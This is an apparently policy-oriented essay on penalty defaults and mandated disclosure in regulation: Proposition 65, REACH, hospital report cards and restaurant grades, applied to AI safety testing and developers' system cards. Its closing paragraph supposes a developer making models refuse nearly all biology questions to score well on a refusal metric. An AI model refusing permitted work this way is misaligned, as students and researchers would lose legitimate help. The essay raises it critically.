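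A penalty default also limits compensation whether or not a miller knows that it is special, while a fine for concealing known facts would fall only on millers that had checked. Suppose a miller hasn't checked its storeroom for a spare shaft and thinks there is a one in five chance it has none. If it stays silent, it pays 1 and bears an expected uncompensated loss of 1.8, for a total of 2.8. If it checks first, it pays 1 when it finds a spare and 5 when it doesn't, which averages 1.8. Checking is therefore worth up to 1 to the miller, before any cost of speaking.

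## Penalty defaults in regulation and their use for AI

Regulators often need facts that only the regulated companies can supply. Under most American environmental law, an activity is legal until an agency shows good reason to restrict it, so a company that produces evidence of harm helps the agency justify regulating the company. The legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen calls this problem the "information bottleneck" in *Framing Rules*. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had about 82,000 synthetic chemicals in its inventory, but only a small fraction had gone through even basic toxicity screening. Companies sometimes produce plenty of data, but often only after an agency has proposed a rule they want to attack.

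Karkkainen (2006), in *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation*, adapted the penalty default from contract law to environmental regulation. A regulatory penalty default is a harsh requirement that a firm can avoid by producing information or an acceptable alternative. In *Hadley v. Baxendale*, the mill owner only had to tell the carrier something he already knew, that his mill would stop without the shaft, but a regulated firm may have to gather new information because officials won't approve its alternative without evidence. Karkkainen thought this especially useful when nobody has the facts yet but the firm is best placed to get them, as with an AI developer that has not tested its model.

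Someone also has to represent outsiders. A carrier can look after its own interests when a miller asks for different terms, but a factory's neighbours take no part in the negotiation. An official therefore decides whether the firm's alternative is good enough. Karkkainen's ideal is an alternative that protects the environment at least as well as the default would.

### Proposition 65

Karkkainen's main example is Proposition 65, which California's voters passed in 1986. It requires businesses with at least ten employees to give a "clear and reasonable warning" before exposing anyone to a chemical that the state lists as a cause of cancer or reproductive harm. The list had more than 950 entries by 2020. A business does not have to warn people if the exposure poses "no significant risk", which for carcinogens means no more than one extra case of cancer among 100,000 people exposed for a lifetime.

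The business has to prove that it is below that line. A group that sued dentists for not warning patients about the mercury in their fillings offered no evidence that the mercury did any harm, but the court ruled that the dentists had to show the risk was insignificant. Anyone can bring such a case after giving 60 days' notice if no public prosecutor is already pursuing it. The penalty can reach $2,500 a day for each violation. A private plaintiff keeps a quarter of it and can also recover legal fees.

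A factory that releases a listed chemical into the air may not know who breathes it, or how much. The factory can publish a warning in a newspaper, but plaintiffs have won cases by arguing that such warnings were inadequate. If it commissions a risk assessment, the other side's experts may criticize the assessment in detail before a jury.

California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment can set a numerical exposure limit for a chemical, and a business that stays within the limit has no duty to warn. Industry therefore wants the Office to set limits quickly and has a reason to give it the toxicity and exposure data it needs. Under ordinary regulation, the same companies would have been happy for the process to take decades. Karkkainen reports that California set nearly 300 limits, faster and more cheaply than conventional regulators do. According to one study he cites, nobody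 challenged any of them in court.

### Cleaner taps and a warning on coffee

Manufacturers also took lead out of taps, ceramics, crystal glasses and the foil caps on wine bottles to avoid having to warn consumers about it. Air emissions of carcinogens fell by 85% in California between 1988 and 1997, compared with 50% nationally. That comparison comes from David Roe, who co-wrote Proposition 65, and the law can't explain the whole gap. Over the same period, companies had to report toxic releases to a federal inventory, conventional pollution rules applied, and attitudes to pollution were changing.

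Polsky and Schwarzman (2020), in *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law*, used archives and interviews with companies to look for benefits of Proposition 65 beyond its warnings and lawsuits. They found that the law had prompted direct restrictions on particular chemicals, such as toxic metals in jewellery, and that other regulators had used its list to start their own programmes. The law also gave companies a way to get ingredient information from reluctant suppliers, because a company selling a finished product needed to know what was in it. A similar rule for AI might lead a hospital software company to demand test results from the developer whose model it uses.

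Polsky used to litigate Proposition 65 cases for the state, and the two researchers call their study "inherently and intentionally lopsided" because they did not weigh the law's faults against its benefits. One fault is that the law gave businesses reason to post warnings even when the risk was trivial. Posting a warning cost very little, while proving that an exposure was insignificant might take expensive science. Californians encounter the warnings in shops, parking garages and apartment buildings, and for decades a typical one said only that a product or place contained chemicals known to cause cancer or reproductive harm. In 2019, the state exempted coffee after widespread mockery of a proposed cancer warning for it.

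The other main complaint is about the private suits. By 2017, plaintiffs had filed more than 5,000 enforcement suits and sent more than 22,000 notices threatening to sue. Many businesses settle by changing a product or agreeing to warn, which is often what the law's supporters want. But Polsky and Schwarzman acknowledge that some lawyers with little knowledge of toxic chemicals bring cases over trivial exposures, apparently for the money. A handbook on the law includes an unsourced guess that businesses have spent about $1 billion on compliance. Attempts to pass similar laws failed in at least five other states.

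Proposition 65 seems to have produced the most useful information when companies could not safely rely on a stock warning. If AI developers could escape a penalty default by writing "this model may assist with dangerous activities" on their websites, they would all do so, and nobody would learn anything from it.

### No data, no market

The European Union's main chemicals regulation, REACH, which took effect in 2007, has a harsher default. Under a rule headed "No data, no market", a company may not make or import a tonne or more of a substance per year until it registers the substance with the European Chemicals Agency. The company must submit data on the substance's properties and hazards, with more data required at higher tonnages. From ten tonnes a year, it must also assess the substance's safety. Companies that register the same substance share data, so they don't have to repeat the same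 animal tests.

Polsky and Schwarzman note that REACH mainly applies before a chemical reaches the market, while Proposition 65 applies afterwards. A company can't use a warning label to avoid registering under REACH. It can only avoid registering by staying out of the European market or below a tonne, so this default is close to a mandate for a company with a valuable product.

REACH has produced a lot of data, with registrations for more than 20,000 substances, but some of the data is poor. Before issuing a registration number, the agency checks that the file is complete, but the regulation specifically excludes data quality from this check. The agency examines quality later, and only for some files. The EU has since raised the minimum share it must examine from 5% to 20%. A chemical with poor data can therefore be on sale for years before anyone objects. An AI regulator that accepted safety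 evaluations without checking their quality would have the same problem, and it would be worse because developers replace their models much faster than chemical companies replace their products.

### A presumption of negligence

A legislature could apply the same idea to AI through the courts. People who sue an AI developer in the United States usually have to prove that it was careless. The law could instead presume carelessness if the developer had not published tests for the danger in question. The developer would then have to show that it took reasonable care.

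Suppose again that a developer's customers don't care about danger to strangers. Its model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, a test costs 1, and publishing a bad result would cost another 30 in investigations and delays. A dangerous model has a 25% chance of causing harm of 300. Victims win 80% of cases under the presumption and 20% under ordinary negligence law, which applies again if the developer publishes its tests.

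| Situation | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of testing and publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence law | 3 | 10 |
| Presumption of negligence | 12 | 10 |
| Presumption, and the developer thinks danger is 60% likely | 36 | 28 |
| Presumption, but a published bad result also lets victims win 80% of cases | 12 | 19 |
| Presumption, but the developer can pay only 100 | 4 | 8 |

The presumption makes testing cheaper than silence, and it puts the most pressure on the developers that most strongly suspect danger, because they expect the most lawsuits. With a flat fine of 9 for silence instead, the average developer would test, since testing adds only 7 to its costs, but a developer that thought danger was 60% likely would pay the fine rather than spend an expected 19.

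But a published bad result also gives victims strong evidence. If it helps them as much as the presumption does, the developer is better off saying nothing. The developer might still test if it could fix what it found, as under a plain duty to publish. If a repair cost 10 and spared it the investigations and lawsuits, testing would cost only 3 on average.

The most serious difficulty is in the last row of the table, where a developer that can pay for only a third of the harm stays silent. After a pandemic, a developer might be able to pay far less than that. The presumption also wouldn't help victims prove causation, so it has the same weaknesses as ordinary liability when the harm is catastrophic.

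### Treating an untested model as dangerous

A regulator could instead assume that an untested model has the dangerous ability and restrict it on that basis. The developer might have to limit the model to vetted customers, or add the safeguards needed for a model that could help someone make a pathogen. The regulator would lift the restrictions once the developer provided adequate test results. Anthropic in effect applied this rule to itself when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

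This protects outsiders while the developer stays silent, and it doesn't depend on the developer's ability to pay or on victims discovering that AI was involved. It also changes the incentive to test. Suppose the restrictions would cost a developer 20 over the life of a model, and a bad test result would leave them in place but have no other consequences. A test costing 1 is then worth running if there is more than a one in 20 chance that the model is safe. If officials respond to bad results with investigations that cost the developer another 30, a developer that thinks danger is 60% likely will again prefer not to test, but its model will stay restricted.

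The difficulty is deciding which tests are good enough. Proposition 65 has a numerical risk threshold, and toxicologists have had decades to develop ways of estimating whether an exposure exceeds it. Nobody has an equivalent threshold or method for a model's ability to help with a bioweapon. As with a duty to test, someone other than the developer would have to judge how thorough the developer's testing was.

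The default would have to apply before a developer releases a model's weights, because nobody can restrict the copies once people have downloaded them. A rule triggered by a sale would also miss models that developers use only internally.

Some people in the industry want to go further. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party tests of models above a computing threshold, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate those dangers. He also proposed that the government block or reverse the release of models that do not meet high safety standards (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2026). This would combine "no data, no market" with a safety standard, so a developer could not enter the market just by publishing an alarming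 result.

### Protection in return for an audit

Lawmakers can also protect developers from lawsuits on the condition that they accept an audit. Developers have no special protection now, so this would be a safe harbour for those that accept rather than a penalty for those that refuse. To make it a penalty default, a legislature would first have to protect every developer and then remove the protection from the unaudited ones.

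*Catastrophic Liability* describes the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits American nuclear operators' liability for radiation damage to the most insurance the industry can get. The paper suggests that a similar cap could persuade AI developers to adopt rigorous safety standards and document their work. It also acknowledges that a cap doesn't limit the damage itself. Someone else has to pay for damage above the cap, or the victims go uncompensated. A cap is also worth little to a developer that couldn't have paid more than the capped amount anyway.

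California considered a much more generous offer in the original version of Senate Bill 813, from March 2025, which would have let private bodies certify AI models. Certification would have been a complete defence against claims for injury and property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected in its analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), that immunity removes a reason to take care and leaves injured people to absorb the losses. The attorney general would have chosen the certifiers but could not have changed their plans for certifying models. The bill's sponsor, the organisation Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

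The version that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 offers much less. Under the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", but no developer has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, an audit carried out to a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The clause mentions only that an audit took place, though a court would presumably also ask about its result.

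This probably changes less than it appears to. American courts already consider industry standards when deciding whether a company took reasonable care, and they can require more than the industry's usual practice. *Catastrophic Liability* cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost. A jury could reason the same way about a developer that skipped an affordable audit, with or without SB 813.

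The act also gives the public little information. Approved auditors must report each year on their methods, governance and funding, but the act does not require them to publish their findings about any developer. Its most useful effect may be to create a supply of qualified auditors for stricter laws, such as the one in Illinois.

### Signing the EU's Code or proving compliance another way

The closest thing to a penalty default now in force for frontier AI is the choice the EU gives developers of whether to sign its Code of Practice. The AI Act's duties apply either way, so a company that doesn't sign still has to prove that it complies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with the Code's. The company may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about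 what it is doing. If a company signs, the Commission focuses on whether it follows the Code.

Companies can sign individual chapters of the Code. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) reports that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. xAI therefore still has to prove that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Signing may also help a company facing a fine, because the Commission considers its commitments under the Code when setting the amount, according to *The AI Act’s GPAI Code*.

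The default that developers want to avoid is mostly paperwork and scrutiny. Karkkainen describes a similar default for American federal agencies, which must write a long environmental impact statement for any project with significant effects. Agencies often redesign projects until the effects fall below that threshold. This probably improves many projects, but nobody can read a full statement, and nobody reliably checks whether the agency makes the changes it promised. The EU's Code avoids part of this problem because signatories still have to send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models.

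The arrangement also needs a credible threat. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with €20 billion in revenue, 3% is €600 million, far more than California's $1 million. But the evaluation unit has a staff of 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team that small can closely watch one or two developers that refuse to sign, but not every developer, so the threat works better when most companies sign.

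According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and asked developers of the most capable models additional questions.

### Weak threats and excessive ones

For years, landowners largely ignored one American penalty default because breaking the law was cheaper. The Endangered Species Act forbids harming a protected animal's habitat, but since 1982 landowners have been able to get an exemption by submitting a conservation plan. Few applied, because a plan requires detailed information about the land and its species, which is expensive to collect, and enforcement was so patchy that someone who built without an exemption would probably go unpunished.

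In the 1990s, Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt used the prospect of protecting the California gnatcatcher, a small songbird, to get developers and local governments to negotiate. Protection would have threatened development across much of the fast-growing south of the state. By September 2001, there were more than 360 conservation plans across the country, covering 30 million acres. Some landowners said that this pressure felt like extortion, and Karkkainen concedes that the line between the two is a fine one. An official who could keep an untested AI model off the market would have similar power, and might use it to get concessions unrelated to safety. Publishing in advance what evidence will lift the restriction would make this harder.

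A threat can also be too drastic to carry out. Under the Clean Air Act, each state must write a plan for meeting national air quality standards, or the EPA will write one for it. Most states have written their own. But critics doubt that the EPA has the staff or political support to take over from many states at once, and states may exploit this by submitting optimistic forecasts. A government might be just as reluctant to withdraw an AI model once hospitals and millions of other users depend on it. Officials might be willing to carry out a smaller threat, such as a temporary limit on new customers.

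Congress found another solution in 1984, after the EPA had spent a decade failing to regulate hazardous waste. It banned the disposal of untreated hazardous waste on land, one category at a time. Each ban would take effect automatically on a fixed date, so no official needed the courage to impose it. Companies could keep disposing of waste on land only if they treated it to standards that the EPA had yet to write. The EPA met every deadline. The waste industry had a strong reason to help, because without the standards its customers would have had nowhere to put their waste.

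An AI law could work the same way. It might restrict all new frontier models from a certain date unless developers tested them by a method the regulator had approved. Developers would then want the regulator to approve good methods soon, and have a reason to share what they know about testing. They would also lobby for methods that are easy to pass, so outside experts would need a say in which ones are approved.

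### When a penalty default beats a mandate

A mandate is simpler than a penalty default when lawmakers already know what to ask. They can require a developer to state whether it ran a particular test, or to report a theft of model weights. Penalty defaults also do not work when nobody can tell that a developer is withholding something. Anyone can see that a developer has published no bioweapons test, but a developer that hides a theft looks just like one that has had none, so the default would never be applied.

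A penalty default works better than a legally specified test when the regulator knows which danger worries it but not how best to measure it. If a law names a test, developers may run it with little effort and stop there. Under a penalty default, a developer stays restricted until it persuades a sceptical official, so it has a reason to bring better evidence than the law could have specified.

A penalty default can also be cheaper than a mandate. Suppose a small company builds a specialised biology model for ten vetted laboratories. If untested models can by default be sold only to vetted laboratories, the company loses nothing by accepting that limit and can skip a costly test from which its customers would learn little. A mandate would make it pay for the test anyway.

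When a model could harm outsiders, letting developers accept a penalty default instead of testing is safe only if the default protects those outsiders. Restricting the untested model can protect them. Weakening the developer's position in court cannot protect them from a catastrophe that causes many times more damage than the developer could pay for, so if that is the only default available, a duty to test is better.

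## Why mandated disclosure often fails, and where it has worked

A duty to test and publish protects people only if someone can use the results. Other industries have had disclosure duties for decades, and their record is discouraging. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred laws that require one party to give another information, including laws for car dealers, hospitals, pawnshops, dog breeders and barber schools. They then reviewed research on whether these laws improve people's decisions and concluded that the laws regularly fail to.

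They accept that information sometimes helps. They criticize laws that require a specialist to give a standard set of facts to someone facing an unfamiliar choice, such as a borrower picking a loan or a patient considering surgery.

### A long chain of steps

For a disclosure mandate to work, lawmakers have to find a real problem, correctly judge that disclosure will solve it, choose the right facts and describe them clearly. Firms then have to interpret the law, collect the facts and present them well. Readers have to notice the information, understand it, and work out what it means for their decision. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that the three groups rarely all succeed, so failure is inherent in the method.

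Lawmakers often respond to a scandal or tragedy that may not be typical. Disclosure appeals to them because it costs the government almost nothing and doesn't restrict prices or products. In 1968 the US Senate voted 92 to 0 to pass the Truth in Lending Act, which requires lenders to state the cost of credit in a standard form.

The Clery Act, passed in response to the rape and murder of a student in her dormitory, shows how much can go wrong once disclosure is mandated. It requires about 6,600 American colleges to publish three years of crime statistics. Colleges must count aggravated assaults by victim but robberies by incident, so the robbery of five people at once counts as one crime. An expert who audits colleges said she had never found one that fully complied. A college that patrols more and encourages students to report crimes will record more of them, so it looks more dangerous than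 a careless one. When colleges still had to hand out printed copies, one person who visited the dormitories on delivery day found bins full of them.

Firms that choose their own words can make bad facts sound good. When American health plans had to reveal how they paid their doctors, almost none mentioned that the payments might lead doctors to give worse care, and more often they said the payments rewarded better care. Even people who try to be clear can be misunderstood. European guidelines used the word "common" for side effects that affect 1% to 10% of people taking a medicine, but patients took it to mean about 45% and doctors about 25%. A system card that calls a risk "low" could easily cause the same confusion.

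People seldom read the terms disclosed to them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite research by Yannis Bakos and colleagues, who found that about one person in 1,000 scrolled through online contract terms before agreeing to them. Those few spent a median of 29 seconds on pages that averaged more than 2,000 words. One software company offered $1,000 in its licence agreement to anyone who got in touch, and nobody claimed the money until four months and 3,000 downloads later.

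People pay more attention to their health than to software licences, but disclosure often fails in medicine too. In one study of conversations between doctors and patients, only 9% of decisions met the researchers' criteria for a complete discussion, which included the alternatives, the risks and what the patient wanted. In another study, researchers sent patients an explanation by post of how health plans paid doctors, telephoned to test each patient's understanding, and repeated whatever the patient had missed. Patients learned a lot, but most still answered no more than half of the questions correctly.

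### Fifty forms at a mortgage closing

One disclosure can contain more than its reader can absorb, which Ben-Shahar and Schneider call the overload problem. A regulator can try to solve it by writing a shorter, clearer form. But readers also face an accumulation problem, because they receive so many disclosures that even the good ones go unread.

Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, illustrates this with mortgages. After the financial crisis, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau redesigned the forms that explain a home loan, and the new versions did well in its careful experiments. But a borrower signing for a real loan receives at least 50 forms, totaling more than 100 pages, and the Bureau's is just one of them. Other laws require the rest, on subjects such as insurance, tax, privacy and fraud, and no single agency has the power to reduce the number of forms.

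Ben-Shahar compares people's attention to a common pasture that every lawmaker grazes. If a borrower is willing to spend an hour on 50 forms, each form gets 72 seconds. A 51st form takes less than two seconds from each of the others, so the lawmaker who adds it sees almost no harm. But when 50 lawmakers reason this way, the borrower has only 72 seconds for the most important form.

Simplifying also has limits, because a short form can leave out what makes the decision hard. Bubb (2015), in *TMI?*, a review of the book, gives the example of the annual percentage rate, the single figure that American lenders must show for a loan. It helps borrowers compare 30-year fixed-rate loans, but not decide whether to choose a shorter loan or accept a penalty for early repayment in return for a lower rate.

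Even one extra sentence of disclosure can lead fewer people to understand a true claim. *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* (Craswell 2013) describes an experiment with an advertisement that truthfully said UPS charged less than FedEx for delivery by 10:30 the next morning. Of the people who saw it, 37% wrongly concluded that UPS was also cheaper for delivery by 5:00 in the afternoon. Adding a line explaining that the comparison covered only morning deliveries reduced this to 29%, but it also reduced the share who correctly understood that UPS was cheaper in the morning, from 47% to 33%.

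### What counts as failure

Craswell, who used to work at the Federal Trade Commission, agrees with about 85% of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument, but objects that they never say how much a disclosure has to achieve to count as a success. They cite a finding that 90% of consumers misunderstand how the annual percentage rate relates to the interest rate a lender quotes. The 10% who do understand it may be enough to justify the disclosure, depending on what it costs and how much those people gain. As far as Craswell could tell, none of the studies they rely on weighed total costs against total benefits and found a net loss.

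He also questions the chain of steps, because most steps can succeed for some readers and fail for others. Suppose a restaurant has to display a poor hygiene grade. Of its 1,000 customers a week, 60% notice the grade, 60% of those understand it, 60% of those remember it when choosing where to eat, and 60% of those go elsewhere. About 130 customers complete all four steps. If the restaurant earns $8 from each meal after paying for ingredients, it loses about $1,040 a week, so it has reason to spend $500 a week on cleaning to win them back. The other 870 customers then eat in a cleaner restaurant, even though the grade didn't change where they ate.

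Craswell calls a disclosure static if it aims to help buyers choose among existing products, and dynamic if it aims to make sellers improve them. Evidence that readers are confused counts heavily against a static disclosure but much less against a dynamic one. For example, Ben-Shahar and Schneider report that only 22% of people in one study could use a nutrition label to work out the net carbohydrates in two slices of bread. Judging the label's dynamic effect would require checking whether bakers changed their bread.

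Bubb adds that a disclosure can change what people do without teaching them anything. When Starbucks branches had to display calorie counts, average calories per purchase fell by 6%. Surveys found that customers did not know the calorie counts significantly better, but more of them mentioned calories, health or nutrition when explaining what they had bought. Bubb also cites an estimate that Canada's graphic pictures of smoking-related disease on cigarette packets reduced the number of smokers by 12% to 20%. But he points out that if a government knows what people ought to choose, it can often get better results by restricting the product directly.

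Ben-Shahar and Schneider want lawmakers to start from a presumption against mandated disclosure. Bubb would rather test each proposal with no presumption either way. He contrasts their book with *Full Disclosure*, in which Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil examined eight disclosure policies in detail and judged six at least moderately effective. Bubb doubts that three-quarters of all disclosure laws work. Neither book examined a random sample, so neither can be used to estimate how often disclosure works in general.

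### Disclosure instead of regulation

The law professor Lauren Willis thinks Ben-Shahar and Schneider blame the wrong thing. In an essay for The Regulatory Review, she calls disclosure "a fig leaf for not regulating". One of her examples is an American car dealer who hands over the keys before any lender has agreed to finance the sale. The buyer stops looking for a loan and may no longer have the old car, so the dealer can later insist on worse terms. Willis wants the law to forbid this practice rather than require a contract that explains it more clearly.

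Ben-Shahar and Schneider share some of this concern, since they list crowding out better regulation among the drawbacks of disclosure. California's record on AI fits the pattern in one respect, since SB 53 followed the veto of SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that failed safety tests.

The ban would not necessarily have worked better. Craswell observes that most of the difficulties lawmakers have with disclosure also arise in regulating products directly. They still have to identify the real problem, pick a standard and write it down clearly, often after the same unrepresentative scandal. A legislature that can't say which tests a developer should publish would also struggle to say which tests a model should pass. Overload is an exception, because a rule about the product gives consumers nothing to read. Willis's objection is therefore most persuasive when the government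 already knows what safe conduct looks like, as it does with the car dealer.

### Grades in restaurant windows

The best-known success is in Los Angeles County, which in 1998 began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene grade, from A to C, in the window. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, customers became more responsive to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. Customers moving from dirty restaurants to clean ones couldn't explain the whole drop, so Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurants had become cleaner.

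Other cities copied the idea with much less success. A 2012 study by Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, found essentially no health benefit from restaurant grades in New York, San Diego and several other places. In San Diego, 99% of restaurants got an A, so diners could learn almost nothing from the grade. In New York, a restaurant's score one year poorly predicted its score at later inspections. Craswell's summary of Ho's findings lists several reasons. Inspectors had wide discretion over how to score a violation, and the form emphasised problems that health experts no longer consider the most serious. A restaurant with a low grade could ask for another inspection and display only the later result. Inspectors therefore spent much of their time revisiting restaurants with a B that were seeking an A, and relatively little on those with a C.

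The Los Angeles result is also disputed. Ho and other critics later pointed to a large salmonella outbreak in Southern California shortly before the grades began, which could have made illness fall afterwards whether or not restaurants improved. Jin and Leslie replied in 2019 with *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. Even if their original estimate is right, the other cities show that copying the grade card isn't enough. Better inspections might have made New York's grades work, but as Craswell notes, inspections as bad as New York's would also have undermined a law that closed every restaurant without an A.

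### Factories and toxic chemicals

The Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, requires American companies to report each year how much of certain chemicals they release. It doesn't limit the releases or fine anyone for them. Even so, reported releases fell by more than 40% in roughly the first decade, and the programme became the standard example of disclosure that works. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency called it one of their most important weapons against pollution.

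*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* disputes this reputation. After examining the Inventory and several other programmes, it concludes that environmental disclosure laws largely fail to meet their goals. One reason is that very few people look up the factories near their homes, and those who do need help working out the health risk from a given quantity of a chemical.

The reported fall is also hard to interpret. A company can estimate its releases instead of measuring them, so it can report a lower figure just by changing its estimation method. It can also switch to a chemical that isn't on the list. Some of the reductions were surely real, but other pollution laws applied to the same factories over the same years and may have caused them.

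Both problems could arise with AI. A developer that reports its own test results may improve them by making the model safer or by asking easier questions, and a reader who sees only the score can't tell which it did.

### Report cards for hospitals

Hospital report cards changed what doctors did, partly for the worse. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, by hospital and by surgeon. A 2003 study by David Dranove and colleagues compared elderly heart patients in those states with patients in states without report cards. As Ben-Shahar and Schneider summarise the findings, doctors and hospitals became more reluctant to treat severely ill patients. Healthier patients went to the higher-rated hospitals and sicker patients to the lower-rated ones. Costs rose and outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest.

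Suppose a surgeon has 90 ordinary patients, each with a 1% risk of dying in surgery, and ten very ill ones, each with a 20% risk. If the surgeon operates on all 100, about 2.9 deaths can be expected. If the surgeon turns away the very ill, the death rate on the published report card falls from 2.9% to 1%. But if 40% of the very ill die without surgery, the expected number of deaths among the original 100 rises by two, to 4.9.

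Statisticians can adjust the figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient may notice risks that the adjustment misses. Another study found that nursing homes put more effort into the kinds of care that appeared in their ratings and less into the kinds that didn't.

Patients hardly used the ratings, and in one survey less than 1% knew how their hospital or surgeon had scored. The providers reacted anyway, which suggests that a firm may care a great deal about a published comparison even if few of its customers read it. Whether its reaction helps anyone depends on what the comparison measures.

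### Labels on salad dressing

Food labels give the most direct evidence on what a mandate adds when some firms already disclose voluntarily. Before American law made nutrition labels compulsory in the 1990s, makers of low-fat salad dressing usually printed the fat content and makers of high-fat dressing usually didn't. Bubb reports that the economist Alan Mathios found that fat content varied considerably among the unlabelled dressings, so shoppers couldn't tell which of them had the most fat. Complete unraveling would have left only the fattest dressings unlabelled. Once every bottle had a label, sales of the fattest dressings fell significantly.

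Ben-Shahar and Schneider reply that tastes may already have been changing, and that people who cut down on one fatty food often eat more of another. Such substitution limits the labels' health benefits, but it doesn't alter the finding that compulsory labels gave shoppers information many sellers had withheld, and that enough shoppers used it to affect sales.

### What helps a mandate work

| Mandate | What readers see | What they can decide | How firms or buyers responded | Main doubt |
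|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | One letter in the window | Where to eat | Inspection scores rose in Los Angeles | Unreliable inspections elsewhere; disputed health effect |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Yearly amounts of each chemical | Little, for most residents | Companies reported lower releases | How much real pollution fell |
| Hospital report cards | Death rates | Where to have surgery | Doctors avoided very ill patients | Better scores, worse care |
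| Salad dressing labels | Grams of fat | Which bottle to buy | Sales of the fattest dressings fell | Overall diets changed less |
| Mortgage forms | At least 50 documents | Whether to sign | Borrowers sign without reading | Whether any redesign can help |

A simple measure helps, particularly when people see it at the moment they choose. Diners see a restaurant's letter grade on the way in, when they can still go somewhere else nearby, whereas borrowers see the mortgage forms at the closing, after choosing a house and a lender. But simplicity isn't enough, since San Diego's grades were as simple as those in Los Angeles. The measure also has to be accurate and differ between good firms and bad ones.

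Craswell thinks that whether a disclosure shows differences between firms matters at least as much as whether it is simple, and uses cigarettes as an example. From 1970 every American packet had the same health warning, and no cigarette company chose to publicise it. Tar and nicotine figures differed between brands, so the makers of low-tar cigarettes paid to advertise them. Average tar and nicotine levels fell quickly when smokers could easily get the figures, and slowly or not at all when they couldn't. Most Proposition 65 warnings resemble the uniform health warning, because they don't show which product is worse. One drawback of the tar figures was that smokers might conclude that low-tar cigarettes were safe.

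A mandate can also make voluntary disclosure more effective. Car makers have to show fuel economy on a window sticker, using a method the government sets. Because everyone uses the same method, a company with an efficient car can advertise its result and buyers can compare it with others. Craswell suggests that a government could set the method and let companies decide whether to publish their results. But he warns that an official method can keep an inferior measure in use after a better one appears.

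Expert readers solve part of the attention problem. Companies listed on American stock exchanges publish long reports that few private investors read, but analysts and fund managers read them, and their trades move the share price. Investors who read nothing still benefit from what the analysts learned. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* quotes the legal scholar Paula Dalley, who attributes the success of this system to professional advice, a well-developed market and many intermediaries. People who live near a chemical plant have no comparable system to help them use what the plant discloses.

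Ben-Shahar accepts that information intermediaries, the experts who assess complicated facts and pass on a judgement, can be useful, but argues that they mostly replace mandated disclosure and don't need it for their work. This is true of a restaurant critic, who can taste the food, but much less so of someone comparing surgeons' death rates, which only the hospitals have, or of an outside evaluator who wants to know what a developer found in its private tests.

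Experts can suffer from overload too. In The Regulatory Review's *Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?* (2015), Troy Paredes, a former member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), values disclosure but says that companies' SEC filings too often contain repetition and information that investors can't use. The main audience for those filings is institutional investors, who have money at stake and staff paid to read them. If these readers have to search for the useful parts, other specialists probably will too.

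### How far the critique applies to AI

The research on unread licence agreements is good evidence that few people choosing a chatbot will read a transparency report under SB 53, and that a clearer report would hardly change that. The research applies poorly to METR, the European AI Office and journalists who cover AI safety, because they read system cards as part of their jobs. SB 53 also tries to make developers more careful, which Craswell would call a dynamic aim, and it can succeed at this even if most customers never learn that the reports exist.

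Length is a smaller problem for specialists than for consumers. The longest system cards run to hundreds of pages, but critics complained that the six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro left out key results. A short card can make a developer's work impossible to check if it doesn't show how the developer reached its conclusions.

The accumulation of disclosures is a more serious problem, though still manageable. If six developers each released five models a year, with a 150-page model card for each, they would publish 4,500 pages. At three minutes a page, one specialist could read them all in 225 hours, or less than six working weeks, but a hospital's IT department would not spend that much time on them. Frameworks, audit reports and summaries of internal use would add to the reading, and someone would also have to check the claims, which is harder than reading them.

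A reader can now ask an AI model to search a long card or compare it with last year's. This should help with both overload and accumulation, if the reader checks the answers. But it can't recover a result the developer left out, or show how hard the developer tried to make its own model do something dangerous.

AI also lacks the simple, comparable measures that helped elsewhere. A gram of fat means the same thing on every label, but two developers testing whether their models can help with a bioweapon may use different questions, graders and amounts of effort. Their scores can't be compared, so a better result from one puts little pressure on the other. A common test would increase that pressure, as official fuel economy figures did for cars. But it would need to be replaced often, because a test that challenges today's models may be too easy for next year's.

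Any published score could have the same side effects as the hospital report cards. If customers and officials judged developers by the share of dangerous biology questions their models refused, a developer could score well by having its models refuse nearly all biology questions. Students and medical researchers would lose a useful tool, much as very ill patients lost access to surgeons. A count of safety incidents could mislead readers, as the Clery Act does, by making the developer that monitors its models most closely look the worst.

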